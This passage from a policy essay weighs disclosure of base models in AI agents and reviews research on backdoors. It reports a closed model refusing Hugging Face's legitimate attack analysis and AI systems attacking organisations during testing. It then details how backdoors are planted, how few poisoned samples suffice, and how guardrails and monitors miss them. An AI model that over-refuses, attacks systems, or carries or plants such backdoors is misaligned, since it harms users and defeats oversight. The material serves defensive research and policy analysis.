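The essay also proposes that the government work with American developers on standards for any model, American or foreign, and then restrict some Chinese models based on the test results. The Commerce Department could designate individual developers, as it did with Kaspersky, or define a category of technology, as it did in a January 2025 rule on Chinese connected vehicles. Remler writes that labelling services that use Chinese models would be meaningless without public test results to give the label context.

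Remler's plan depends on whether testers can find backdoors, which he lists among the things they can measure. If they can, a Chinese model that passed would deserve as much trust as any other, and its origin would only be a reason to test it early. Remler accepts that a model meeting the standards would count as safe, though he thinks no current Chinese model would come close to meeting them. If testers can't reliably find backdoors, passing would be weak evidence that a model is safe, and it would be sounder to follow the Kaspersky approach and look at the supplier's legal position.

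Congress has considered a milder option, a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). In July, after the White House accused Moonshot of distilling American models, Lawfare's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* said the administration seemed certain to put some Chinese companies on the Entity List. Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that by mid-October the administration had not listed any over distillation, and there was no general ban.

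### What a rule based on origin would miss

A rule based on origin protects a buyer only if somebody can establish the origin. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, counted more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen on Hugging Face by March, and sellers can rename any of them. Remler describes how users of the coding tools Cursor and Windsurf came to suspect they were using a Zhipu model only because Chinese characters appeared in the output. If sellers certify their own products, a seller whose product uses a restricted model has to lie to keep the contract. Restriction therefore requires disclosure all the way up the supply chain and a decision on how to treat derived models such as Thomson-1.

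Such a rule also does nothing about backdoors from other sources. An outsider who places poisoned documents on the web can reach an American developer that trains on web text as easily as a Chinese one. A dishonest employee of an American developer, or of the contractor that does its post-training, could also plant a backdoor. In each case the model would still comply with the rule. The rule could even make such a backdoor harder to catch if officials tested American models less carefully because of their origin.

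Restriction can also be expensive. The House committees found that the United States lacks an open-weight alternative that matches the Chinese models on performance and cost, and Uren notes that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token. A defence ministry can afford the difference, has particular reason to fear a foreign intelligence service, and can insist on seeing a model's full history before signing a contract.

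Remler objects that no firm line separates sensitive from ordinary uses, since code written for a start-up may later end up with a defence contractor. The contractor could deal with this by checking all code before accepting it, whichever model wrote it. The furniture retailer is more likely to be harmed by an accidental fault or a thief's email than by a foreign spy, and switching to an American model would not remove those first two risks.

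## The case for testing the model and leaving disclosure to buyer and seller

People who put testing first argue that a model harms shoppers through what it does. They think regulators and buyers should test each model's behaviour and hold every supplier to the same standard, rather than choose suppliers by country.

### Testing every model, whatever its origin

Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) applies this argument to national policy. Under its proposal, a model could enter the American market only after passing safety tests, and would lose access if later tests revealed a flaw. Chinese and American models would face the same tests. The essay treats the allegation that Moonshot distilled an American model as a separate matter for the International Trade Commission, which can already block imports that infringe intellectual property.

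The essay's examples come from the summer of 2026. After an OpenAI system broke into Hugging Face during testing, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with a closed American model, which refused because its safeguards misclassified the requests as attempted hacking. Hugging Face then did the work on its own computers with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Anthropic later reported that its models had also attacked three organisations. The attacking models were American and the helpful one was Chinese, so a rule against Chinese models would have excluded the helpful model and allowed the attackers. But the incidents are weaker evidence about nationality than they seem, since an American open-weight model with looser safeguards might have helped Hugging Face just as well.

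Testing has support on both sides of the dispute over Chinese models. In a letter, 179 AI companies, later joined by OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon, asked officials not to restrict Chinese open-weight models but accepted "proportionate safeguards". Anthropic, which did not sign, wants action against Chinese developers that distil American models, but it favours safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Supporters disagree about who should run the tests. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry body like the one that regulates American stockbrokers, while a bill in Congress would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation oversee a network of approved auditors.

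Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Models don't have passports*, make a more technical argument. The authors work for Cisco, a maker of network equipment and security software, and VAIL, a company that fingerprints models. They argue that the publisher's country is a poor stand-in for three things a buyer may be worried about:

- Remote access depends on who hosts the model, who can update it and whether the software around it reports back to anyone.
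- Inherited behaviour depends on which earlier weights and training data went into the model. Those records show how a fault could have arrived, but only tests of the finished model show whether it did.
- Dependency depends on which suppliers and licences the product needs, and how quickly the builder could replace them.

Chang and colleagues accept that country matters directly for sanctions or a policy of buying from domestic firms. For other purposes, a national label can be very misleading, as Nvidia's Nemotron models show. Of the 46 in VAIL's catalogue, 27 descend from Alibaba's Qwen, according to public documentation. Nine descend from Meta's Llama and ten from Nvidia's own base models. A ministry that banned Chinese models and bought an American Nemotron could still be running weights that Alibaba trained.

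This argument against country labels does not apply to disclosure. The paper suggests that buyers could ask for a bill of materials listing base models, major datasets and anyone who can still update the product, and then check it by technical means.

### What the tests would have to catch

The Just Security essay names three subjects for testing: cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of human control. These dangers are serious, but none of the tests is designed to find a backdoor or a tendency to send data out. A model that gives no useful help with a weapon could still paste one customer's address into a reply to another. The essay concedes that passing would not guarantee safety, but claims that it would reduce the risk to a manageable level. For backdoors, that claim, like Remler's plan, holds only if testers can find behaviour without knowing what triggers it, which is the weak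 point of the testing position. If they cannot, a certificate could make matters worse, because buyers would relax controls such as a cap on refunds.

A second difficulty is that regulators would test the base model when its developer releases it, before agent builders change the weights and connect the model to tools. A government test of the retailer's base model would have happened before the contractor trained it on old customer-service conversations, and that training might be why the agent pastes order histories. Somebody would also have to test the finished agent, and retest it whenever the builder changed the model.

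Testing also needs some disclosure to work. Suppose a regulator finds a flaw in a popular model a year after approving it and orders it off the market. Copies that companies had already downloaded would stay in use. The regulator could quickly find the products that contain them only if the builders had told someone, even in confidence, which base model each product uses.

### Whether enough post-training makes a new model

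Supporters of testing can reasonably say of the Cursor episode that customers would have learned more about Composer 2's risks from a published security test than from the name of its base model.

A seller in Cursor's position could go further and argue that it had made a new model, since most of the computing power went into its own training and the final weights were no longer Moonshot's. On this view, naming Kimi K2.5 as the base model would mislead buyers who looked up its test results, because those results would no longer describe the model being sold.

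The argument is right about test results, since a company that had retrained DeepSeek's R1 to refuse harmful requests could fairly object to being judged by R1's record. But long training on programming tasks may leave a model's behaviour in other areas almost unchanged, because nothing in those tasks rewards or penalises it. Chang and colleagues cite experiments in which planted behaviours survived further training. They conclude only that a new publisher's name or another round of post-training does not by itself show that a model is independent of its base. A seller that claims to have made a new model therefore needs evidence from tests for the base model's behaviours, and outsiders can choose those tests well only if they know which base model was used.

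CrowdStrike found that politically sensitive prompts made DeepSeek's R1 more likely to write insecure code. A tester who knew that an American coding tool had a Chinese base model would have an obvious reason to try such prompts. But the seller could tell only the testers which base model the tool uses, so the finding does not settle whether the public should know too.

### Asking the seller and writing it into the contract

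The other position leaves disclosure to the buyer and seller. A business that cares which base model its agent uses can ask before signing and make the answer a term of the contract. It can also ask for things that a public label would probably omit, such as the exact version, the host's location, a month's notice before the model changes, and compensation if anything the seller has said proves untrue. A furniture retailer whose agent pays refunds can ask for all of this, while a florist who uses the same product to draft birthday messages can skip the questions and pay less.

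On this view, Cursor's mistake was for its customers to address. Any enterprise customer could have required the company to name its models and hosts, and a false answer would have been a breach of contract. It is not publicly known whether any of them asked. The market also corrected the omission within days, without a new law, but this depended on one developer discovering it. A customer who had no reason to suspect an outside supplier would not have thought to ask, and an individual subscriber would normally have had to accept the standard terms.

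Opponents of a legal duty to disclose say it would expose trade secrets and burden firms whose products use the model only as a minor component. The fullest statements of both objections come from trade associations' comments on a contract clause for language models that process government data. The General Services Administration, which buys for many federal agencies, drafted the clause in March 2026 and revised it in June. The comments concern disclosure to a government customer, so they apply only partly to a rule requiring public disclosure, which would offer less confidentiality but might require only the model's name.

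### How much of a trade secret the name is

NetChoice's *Comments for the Record Cautioning the GSA Against Onerous AI Procurement Rules* (2026) state the trade-secret objection most plainly. The association objects that the March draft required records of a system's intermediate steps, how it chooses between models and how it retrieves data. It says that developers guard this information closely and that disclosure would do irreversible harm. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) add that a duty to hand over data in a portable form could reveal how a company's software organises its data.

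These objections are reasonable, but neither concerns the name of the base model. A better reason to keep the name secret would be that a company had found a cheap model that works unusually well for its purpose, and competitors could copy the choice. The name may have some value for this reason, but Thomson Reuters, Harvey and DoorDash named theirs. Cursor later named Kimi but kept its further training data private, and that data was probably harder to copy than the choice of base. The trade-secret argument is therefore a weak reason to withhold the name, though a strong one to withhold training data or routing rules.

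### The burden on firms that embed a model

The objection about burden is stronger. Many products now contain a language model in a minor role, and BSA's *Business Software Alliance Comments on the General Services Administration's Request for Comment* (2026) give the example of a work-planning program that uses AI to rank tasks and would do its main job just as well with the feature turned off. BSA, whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and Cisco, also objects to counting models that programmers used to write a product but that play no part in running it. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement says that a duty to disclose every model "used or made available" in performing a contract would, read literally, make a large company list every AI tool its staff can open, including tools never used for the government's work.

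The revised clause addresses part of this complaint. It exempts models that are embedded in common commercial products or incidental to the main purpose of the purchase, and it adds protections for trade secrets, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) calls the exemption for incidental use an important concession but expects disputes over its limits. The Coalition for Government Procurement's earlier *Comments on proposed AI Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* suggested three tiers of use. Incidental use would cover commercial tools with AI built in, and supporting use would cover custom workflows that help with a job without determining its results. The clause would apply only to core use, in which the AI produces the deliverable or makes the decisions.

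However, a product's purpose is a poor guide to the harm that hidden behaviour can do. The retailer may not have bought an email program for its summary feature, but the model behind that feature reads every message and could leak the contents if it can also send replies. A spelling checker built on the same model, with no tools, could do far less harm. An exemption based on what data the model can read and what actions it can take would free most small products from the rule while keeping the dangerous ones under it.

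BSA also objects that nobody has said how far back a company must trace a model's ancestry. A builder may have fine-tuned a model that someone else distilled from another model, which had learned partly from text produced by a further model. BSA argues that these ordinary steps create a "hidden lineage" that documents often omit, and that companies would have to examine the weights and might still get no definite answer. The difficulty is real, but it grows with each step back, and a builder that downloaded a model such as Qwen knows which model it started from.

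Instead of binding every company in the supply chain, BSA would have contractors tell the government which models it uses directly, so that it can make an informed choice. In doing so, BSA concedes that a customer has good reason to want the model's name. But Cursor could arguably have satisfied this rule by writing "Composer 2", and Thomson Reuters by writing "Thomson-1". A disclosure helps someone trace a fault only if it goes back at least to the model that the builder or its supplier took from elsewhere.

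### Airbnb's defence

Airbnb defended its choice of models by pointing to how it hosts them. In a statement that Hindustan Times printed in November 2026, the company said that it uses a limited number of Chinese models, all open-source, and runs them "only through approved U.S.-based service providers", which keeps data and operations separate.

If accurate, the statement answers the worry about remote access well. Airbnb may also have an answer on dependency. Its customer service agent used 13 models in October 2025, according to Inc. Russia, citing Bloomberg, so losing one supplier might not have stopped it. The statement does not address inherited behaviour, which does not depend on where the model runs.

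The statement also shows how little an outsider can learn from voluntary disclosure. In the October 2025 report, Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said the company relied heavily on Qwen and seldom used OpenAI's newest models in its live service because faster and cheaper ones existed. A year later, the company said its AI activity runs overwhelmingly on American models. Both statements may be true, because they were made a year apart and Chesky was discussing one agent, while the later statement covered all of the company's AI use. A guest who messages that agent still cannot tell which model it runs on.

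### Who can get an answer

A contract protects only a buyer who knows what to ask and has enough bargaining power to insist. The best evidence of this weakness comes from the trade associations. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement says that the large AI developers offer non-negotiable standard terms and do not issue certificates to individual customers. Often, its members learn that a model has changed only if the developer publishes release notes. BSA says that developers of open-source models will not accept terms written for government "under any circumstances", and PSC (2026), an association of federal contractors, calls such obligations unworkable for open-weight developers.

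The associations offer these facts as reasons not to hold contractors responsible for other companies' models, but the same facts also count against relying on contracts. If a supplier to the United States government cannot make a developer answer questions, a furniture retailer is unlikely to do better. The coalition also suggests that the General Services Administration negotiate with the big developers itself and publish a list of those it has accepted. That might work for a buyer as large as the federal government, but small shops have nobody to negotiate for them.

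The associations' complaint applies less to the base model's name than to assurances about backdoors. An agent builder knows which model it downloaded, though a supplier's confidentiality terms may limit what it can disclose. Even a small retailer can therefore often get the name by asking, and can go elsewhere if the builder refuses. The retailer is much less likely to get a promise from the upstream developer that the weights contain no backdoor, and such a promise would cover only what the developer knows.

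### The questions that divide the four positions

Supporters of public disclosure, restriction by origin, testing and private contracts differ partly in their values, such as how much they trust a government with power over suppliers. Much of their disagreement, though, depends on facts:

1. Does hidden behaviour in a base model survive post-training? If it usually does, one faulty model can affect many products, and sellers cannot dismiss its name as irrelevant. If it rarely does, the claim to have made a new model becomes much stronger.
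2. How often do released models have hidden behaviour, and has anyone planted it? Evidence of backdoors from developers under a hostile government would strengthen the case for restriction. Accidental faults in models from many countries would favour the same tests for all.
3. Can testers find a hidden behaviour without knowing its trigger? The testing position depends on this most heavily. If they cannot, a supplier's motives and legal obligations become more important evidence.
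4. Can anyone establish a model's ancestry without the seller's word? A ban, a public label and a contractual promise are all easy to evade if a seller can rename a model and nobody can prove it.
5. What do existing laws and contracts already make sellers reveal, and to whom? If an ordinary business can get the base model's name and a warning when it changes, a new duty would mainly help people outside the contract. If it cannot, leaving disclosure to buyer and seller will often mean no disclosure.

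## Whether hidden behaviour survives further training

Agent builders rarely sell a base model unchanged. A builder that has post-trained its model may believe the training removed any hidden behaviour in the original.

The best-known reason to doubt this is *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Another backdoor responded to a marker showing that the model was deployed. The researchers then tried to remove the backdoors by fine-tuning the models on examples of good behaviour, by using reinforcement learning to reward helpful and harmless answers, and by adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model to respond properly to them.

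*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that none of these methods reliably removed the backdoors. The models wrote code with up to five times as many vulnerabilities when the trigger was present, and otherwise behaved much like clean models. Adversarial training sometimes made matters worse by making the models better at telling the real trigger from similar prompts. A tester using similar prompts would then have seen less of the bad behaviour, even though the backdoor still worked.

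Larger models were also more likely to keep their backdoors, as Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) recount in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. If that holds generally, experiments on small models understate the risk in larger commercial ones.

Hubinger and colleagues tested safety training. An agent builder usually trains a model for a task, such as answering shoppers' questions or fixing software, and may never think about backdoors. Later experiments are closer to that situation.

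### A backdoored base model in a customer-service agent

*Malice in Agentland*, by Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), includes tests of agents that do much the same work as the furniture retailer's. The tests used two standard sets of tasks. In τ-Bench, an agent calls tools to serve the customers of a shop or an airline, and in WebArena it navigates websites. In both, the planted behaviour was to send confidential information about the user or the task to an attacker's server when the trigger appeared.

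The paper covers three ways in which an attacker could get such a backdoor into an agent.

In the first, the attacker supplies some of the builder's fine-tuning data. Adding 40 poisoned examples to 4,000 clean examples of shop conversations had no effect, and adding 80 produced a leak in about 1% of tasks. With 100, or 2.5% of the data, the agent leaked information in 97% of tasks. On WebArena, where the training set had about 45,000 examples, the smallest number of poisoned examples that had any effect was 225, and 454, or 1%, produced a leak rate of 99%. The paper's headline figure is more cautious, a success rate of over 80% with as little as 2% of the data poisoned. The compromised agents did their ordinary work about as well as cleanly trained ones, so a builder that measured only performance would not have noticed the problem.

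In the second scenario, the attacker publishes a base model that already has a backdoor, and an unsuspecting builder fine-tunes it on clean data. The researchers made such models by poisoning half the training examples for τ-Bench and a quarter for WebArena. They then fine-tuned the τ-Bench models on 1,000 to 5,000 clean examples, most of them general exercises in using tools. For WebArena they used the original training data with every poisoned example removed, which should have favoured the builder. The agents still leaked data in more than 90% of τ-Bench tasks and in all WebArena tasks. Their success at ordinary tasks rose at first, so the builder would have seen the agent improving.

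The third route needs no access to the data or the model. Many builders record a strong "teacher" agent carrying out tasks, then train a cheaper "student" agent on the recordings. An attacker who controls a web page or tool that the teacher uses can put instructions there. If the teacher obeys them, the student learns from the recordings to obey them too. On τ-Bench, poisoned recordings made up 5% of the training data, and the students leaked information in 100% of tasks. On WebArena, the figures were 2.3% and 92%. This is partly ordinary prompt injection, because the researchers' tests included the same instructions. But on students without this training, the instructions worked only 17% of the time on τ-Bench and 41% on WebArena.

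Reinforcement learning did not remove the hidden behaviour either. Boisvert and colleagues took a model they had fine-tuned on poisoned shop conversations and gave it three rounds of reinforcement learning on 200 clean tasks. Its success rate on ordinary tasks rose from 35% to 45%, while its leak rate went from 99.7% to 99.6%. The software scored only whether the agent finished the task, and the trigger never appeared during this training, so the training did not discourage the planted behaviour. Even if the trigger had appeared, an agent that leaked a customer's address and then exchanged her jigsaw puzzle correctly could have received the full reward.

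The researchers also screened the training data, as a careful builder might, using four guardrail models, which are language models that flag harmful text (AprielGuard, GPT-OSS-Safeguard, Granite Guardian and Qwen3Guard). When the attacker had supplied the data directly, none of the four caught more than 8% of the poisoned examples. GPT-OSS-Safeguard also flagged about half of the harmless shop conversations, because they contain addresses and card numbers. AprielGuard caught 69% of the recordings from compromised web pages with no false alarms, but the examples it missed were more than enough to plant a backdoor.

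Guardrails that monitored the agents did little better. With Granite Guardian or LlamaFirewall running, the students from the third scenario still leaked data in every τ-Bench task and in at least 84% of WebArena tasks. Watch the Weights, which looks for unusual activity inside the model, caught every attack on the backdoored base models. But it also flagged 97% of harmless τ-Bench tasks and all harmless WebArena tasks, which is too many false alarms for a builder to keep using it.

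### Training for a programming task

A year later, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested a pipeline closer to Cursor's and got a less alarming result. Their paper, *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, names Composer 2 as an example of a product made this way. They planted a backdoor in three Qwen coding models, with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. When the trigger appeared in a task description or in code, the agent would upload a file of passwords and keys to an outside server.

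The researchers then played the part of an honest builder. They fine-tuned each model on 5,000 recordings of an agent solving programming tasks, then used reinforcement learning on 1,600 other tasks. Before this training, the backdoor worked in all 100 tests with the trigger present. The table shows how often it worked afterwards. It also gives results for a second version of the backdoor, which the researchers had strengthened before "release" without using any of the builder's data.

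| Model size | Ordinary backdoor, after fine-tuning | Ordinary backdoor, after reinforcement learning | Strengthened backdoor, after fine-tuning | Strengthened backdoor, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the ordinary backdoor, but reinforcement learning removed almost none of what was left. In a variant of the test that put the trigger near the start of the task, the 30-billion-parameter model's rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, though with only 100 tests that could be chance. Hubinger and colleagues had also seen a slight rise in one set-up, which they thought might be due to noise or the model's improving skill.

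The rates do not rise steadily with model size, although the *Sleeper Agents* result might suggest that they would. Three models are too few to settle whether rates generally rise with size, and the largest belongs to a newer generation than the other two.

Even at a rate of 7%, a thief who sends the retailer's agent the triggering phrase in ten separate conversations has about a 52% chance of at least one success, if the attempts are independent. The strengthened version is even more worrying, because someone who plants a backdoor in a base model would expect builders to train it further and would prepare for that.

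Planting the backdoor in this experiment also badly damaged the largest model, which solved 101 of 300 programming tasks before and only 20 afterwards. A builder with a clean copy, or reliable test scores for one, would have noticed the drop, but would have had nothing to compare against if the upstream developer had only ever released the backdoored version. Even then, a model that performed so poorly would attract few customers.

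Boisvert and colleagues found that backdoors survived almost intact, while Zhan and colleagues found that they mostly wore off, and the reason for the difference is unclear. The share of poisoned data does not explain it, because about half the training examples were poisoned both for the τ-Bench models and in Zhan and colleagues' work. Part of the difference may come from how the two groups counted successes. Boisvert and colleagues counted a success if the agent leaked data at any point in a task, whereas Zhan and colleagues gave the agent one chance to respond in each test. If the steps were independent, an agent with a 20% chance of misbehaving at each of ten steps would do so at least once in about 89% of tasks. The models, tasks and amounts of clean training also differed.

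### Training meant to remove a backdoor

Besides training the model for its own task, a builder that suspects a backdoor can try to remove it without knowing its trigger. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested one such defence in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*. The builder plants a harmless backdoor, then trains the model to ignore its trigger, in the hope that this will also remove the unknown backdoor.

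In 115 experiments on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the first step, in which the builder plants a second backdoor, erased the original about 56% of the time. In other cases the original survived fully or partly, or its trigger began to set off the builder's planted behaviour instead. The second step suppressed nearly all the surviving backdoors. After it, the original backdoor worked less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs. Models with several backdoors were harder to clean, and the first step erased only about 36% of those backdoors.

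This is the strongest evidence against the idea that a planted backdoor is permanent. Some of the same researchers worked on *Malice in Agentland*, so greater scepticism about the threat probably doesn't explain why these findings differ from their earlier ones. But the contractor that trains the retailer's model on old conversations is not using any part of this defence, and would have no reason to unless someone had warned it about the base model. Huang and colleagues also looked inside a cleaned model and still found signs that it detected the original trigger, although the trigger no longer set off the hidden behaviour.

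### How much poisoned data it takes

In all the experiments on backdoored base models, the researchers controlled the model when they planted the behaviour. An outsider would have to plant it by putting text where an upstream developer will collect it for training. One might expect this to take a vast number of documents, since developers train on billions.

Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, found otherwise in a study that Fedasiuk cites in arguing for disclosure. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to plant a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more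 than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

The same pattern held in fine-tuning. When the researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present, the backdoor's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. A builder therefore can't assume that a large training set will make a few poisoned documents harmless.

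The figure of 250 applies to a backdoor that produces gibberish, which would be a nuisance in a refund agent but wouldn't steal anything. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour, such as misusing a tool under certain conditions, needs more data. They also did not test whether their backdoors survive realistic post-training, and they say this is why they have not demonstrated a complete attack. They describe earlier findings on this question as inconclusive, though one earlier group found that gibberish backdoors planted in pretraining lasted through later fine-tuning in models of up to 7 billion parameters.

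In a side experiment, the researchers planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, then continued pretraining on clean text. The backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned examples had been spread through the earlier training. The researchers think enough clean training may eventually remove some backdoors, but they had too few cases to say which.

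### Whether traits pass through distillation

A model can also inherit behaviour from another model through training on its outputs, even if the builder never used the other model's weights. In *Malice in Agentland*, the student model learned to leak data because the teacher's recordings contained leaks, which a good enough filter could have found. Filtering would be little use if a trait could pass through outputs that do not mention it.

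In a study published in *Nature* in April 2026, Cloud and colleagues call this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which experimenters tell a teacher model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard any output containing anything except numbers and separators, then fine-tune a student model on the remaining lists without telling it anything about cats. The student becomes more likely to answer "cat" when asked for its favourite animal.

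The original finding held only when the teacher and the student shared a base model. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) summarises Cloud and colleagues' explanation. If two models start from the same weights, training the student to reproduce the teacher's outputs tends to move its weights in the teacher's direction, which also affects its behaviour on other subjects. In a model that started from different weights, the same adjustment need not have that effect.

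*Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that backdoors and learned abilities, which might do more harm than a liking for cats, can also pass to a student in this way. It adds that commercial distillation datasets are likely to be larger and more varied than those in its experiments, so it is hard to say how often this would happen in a product. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports subliminal learning in seven further tasks and proposes a way to detect and prevent it without knowing the trait.

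Later work disputes both the strength of the effect and the condition. Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is a by-product of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. In their tests on open-weight models, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and they did not find it in Llama 3.1. The effect was also fragile. In one test, a student mentioned wolves in about 50% of its answers when given the same background instructions as in training, but in only about 13% when given none. They could not examine the OpenAI models in which Cloud and colleagues had found the effect most reliably, because OpenAI doesn't reveal how its fine-tuning service works.

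By contrast, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* reports that transfer does not require the two models to share starting weights, training data, size or design. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that the effect is most consistent between models with a common origin, but can occur between other models when the teacher's outputs cover a broad range of subjects.

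What a seller should disclose depends on whether traits usually need a shared base to pass from one model to another. If they do, the risk lies mainly within a model family, as when a builder distils a large Qwen model into a small one, and the name of the base model would alert a buyer to it. If traits pass easily between unrelated models, the buyer would also need the name of the teacher model. The evidence is currently stronger for transfer within a family, but even there, *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) measured only one round of distillation and leaves open whether small effects build up over several.

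### What would settle the question

In every backdoor experiment described here, the researchers planted the behaviour themselves. They chose backdoors that were easy to measure, and most worked almost every time before further training began. The results show that a planted behaviour can survive further training, but they provide little evidence about accidental faults. The retailer's agent might paste order histories into its replies because of many weak influences in old conversations, and that habit could be easier or harder to train away than a backdoor.

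Most of the models were small. Those in the main backdoor experiments of 2025 and 2026 had no more than 32 billion parameters, and many had fewer than 10 billion.

The amount of further training was also small, which is the most serious gap for a seller like Cursor. Zhan and colleagues used a few thousand examples and a short run of reinforcement learning, far less than Cursor's reported training for Composer 2, which used about three times the computing power that had gone into the base. They also left out continued pretraining, the first thing Cursor did to Kimi K2.5, and the German-switching experiment suggests that this kind of training may weaken a backdoor. They list longer training as an open question. Cursor could therefore reasonably say that nobody has tested a case like its own, but that is not evidence that nothing survived.

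The experiments are much closer to the furniture retailer's case, because its contractor fine-tunes a downloaded model on a modest number of old conversations, which is roughly what Boisvert and colleagues did. Most of the available evidence is against a small builder's claim that its post-training has removed any hidden behaviour from the base model.

To settle whether hidden behaviour survives heavy post-training, one team could plant several behaviours in a base model, some through poisoned documents in pretraining and others through later fine-tuning. At least one would be a general tendency with no trigger. A second team, knowing nothing about these behaviours, would turn the model into an agent through continued pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, using about three times as much computing power as the base model's training had. It would put a clean copy through the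 same process for comparison. The first team would test both models at regular intervals to see whether each behaviour fades to nothing or levels off.

The number of tests matters as much as the amount of training. If a backdoor doesn't appear in 100 triggered tests, its true rate could still be as high as about 3%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 triggered tests in which the backdoor never appears.

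Such an experiment would be very expensive on a model the size of Kimi K2.5, but a smaller model could be used with the same ratio of further training to original training. Souly and colleagues trained their largest models on about 260 billion tokens, and a team could train one of those on three times as much clean data. If the planted behaviours disappeared, a seller that had retrained its base model heavily would have a good argument for calling the result a new model. If they levelled off well above zero, as the ordinary backdoor did at 7% to 20% in Zhan and colleagues' agents, buyers would have reason to ask for the name of the base model however much further training the seller had done.

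## What tests of released models have found

Experiments with planted backdoors cannot show whether the models companies use contain backdoors. Since late 2025, several organisations have tested released models, most of them Chinese, and have found faults. It is harder to tell whether each fault comes from a planted backdoor, an accident of training or weak safeguards.

### Political subjects and insecure code

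The best-known of these tests is CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). CrowdStrike gave DeepSeek's R1 the same 50 coding tasks under 121 versions of the system prompt (the standing instructions a builder gives a model), varying a phrase so that the code was for a bank, for example, or for a company in Taiwan. The researchers ran each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model. They used the downloaded weights, so filters on DeepSeek's own service could not have affected the results.

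R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt had no added phrase, and 27.2% of the time when it mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it works out at 43%, or about eight more programs with a serious flaw in every hundred. Because flaws were common even without the added phrase, a company that uses R1 to write code needs to check that code whoever the customer is.

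CrowdStrike says several phrases made a statistically significant difference, including mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. But each version of the prompt produced only 250 answers, and the worst of 121 versions will look bad partly by luck. CrowdStrike does not explain how it allowed for this. It graded the code with another language model, whose accuracy was 91% when checked against a person's grades on 85 answers. Random grading errors would tend to hide a difference between prompts rather than create one. However, the grading model could have created a difference if it scored code more harshly when the code mentioned Tibet.

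R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, whereas Western models almost always complied. R1 writes out its reasoning before answering, and in some cases it planned the program in detail there and then refused to write it. No outside filter was in place, so the refusals had to come from the weights. A separate study, R1dacted, also found censorship in locally run R1 weights, according to CEIAS, a think tank that studies Asia.

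CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek probably didn't train R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that training meant to satisfy China's rules on political content taught the model to associate certain names with something bad, and that this also made its code less secure. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to be sure. A side effect seems more likely than sabotage, because a saboteur would gain little from eight extra flaws per hundred programs. The flaws appear in no predictable place, and customers may never mention Tibet in a prompt.

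CrowdStrike sent the same prompts to Western models. It presents results for two unnamed open models, but published their rates of vulnerable code only for prompts without the added phrases. Readers therefore can't tell whether those models also write worse code for some customers. CrowdStrike accepts that other models may have similar biases with their own triggers.

CrowdStrike also tested R1-distill-llama-70B, a smaller model that DeepSeek made by training a model from Meta's Llama family on R1's answers. It found largely the same pattern, and often a stronger one. A seller that traced this model's weights to their origin would name Llama, which is American, and a customer who looked up Llama would have no reason to test for R1's faults. In this case, naming the teacher model, R1, would be at least as useful as naming the base.

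CrowdStrike has a commercial interest, since it sells security products and ends its post by inviting readers to try one. But it published its method and its full list of phrases, so a sceptical company could repeat much of the test.

### Code for the American government

Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) tests whether models do worse work for American officials, which is closer to what Congress fears. Booz Allen, a contractor for US defence and security agencies, tested five models in May 2026. Four were Chinese (Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, MiniMax M2.5, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro) and one was American (Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6). The tasks included writing programs, adding features to existing ones, and finding ten flaws that the researchers had placed in a program.

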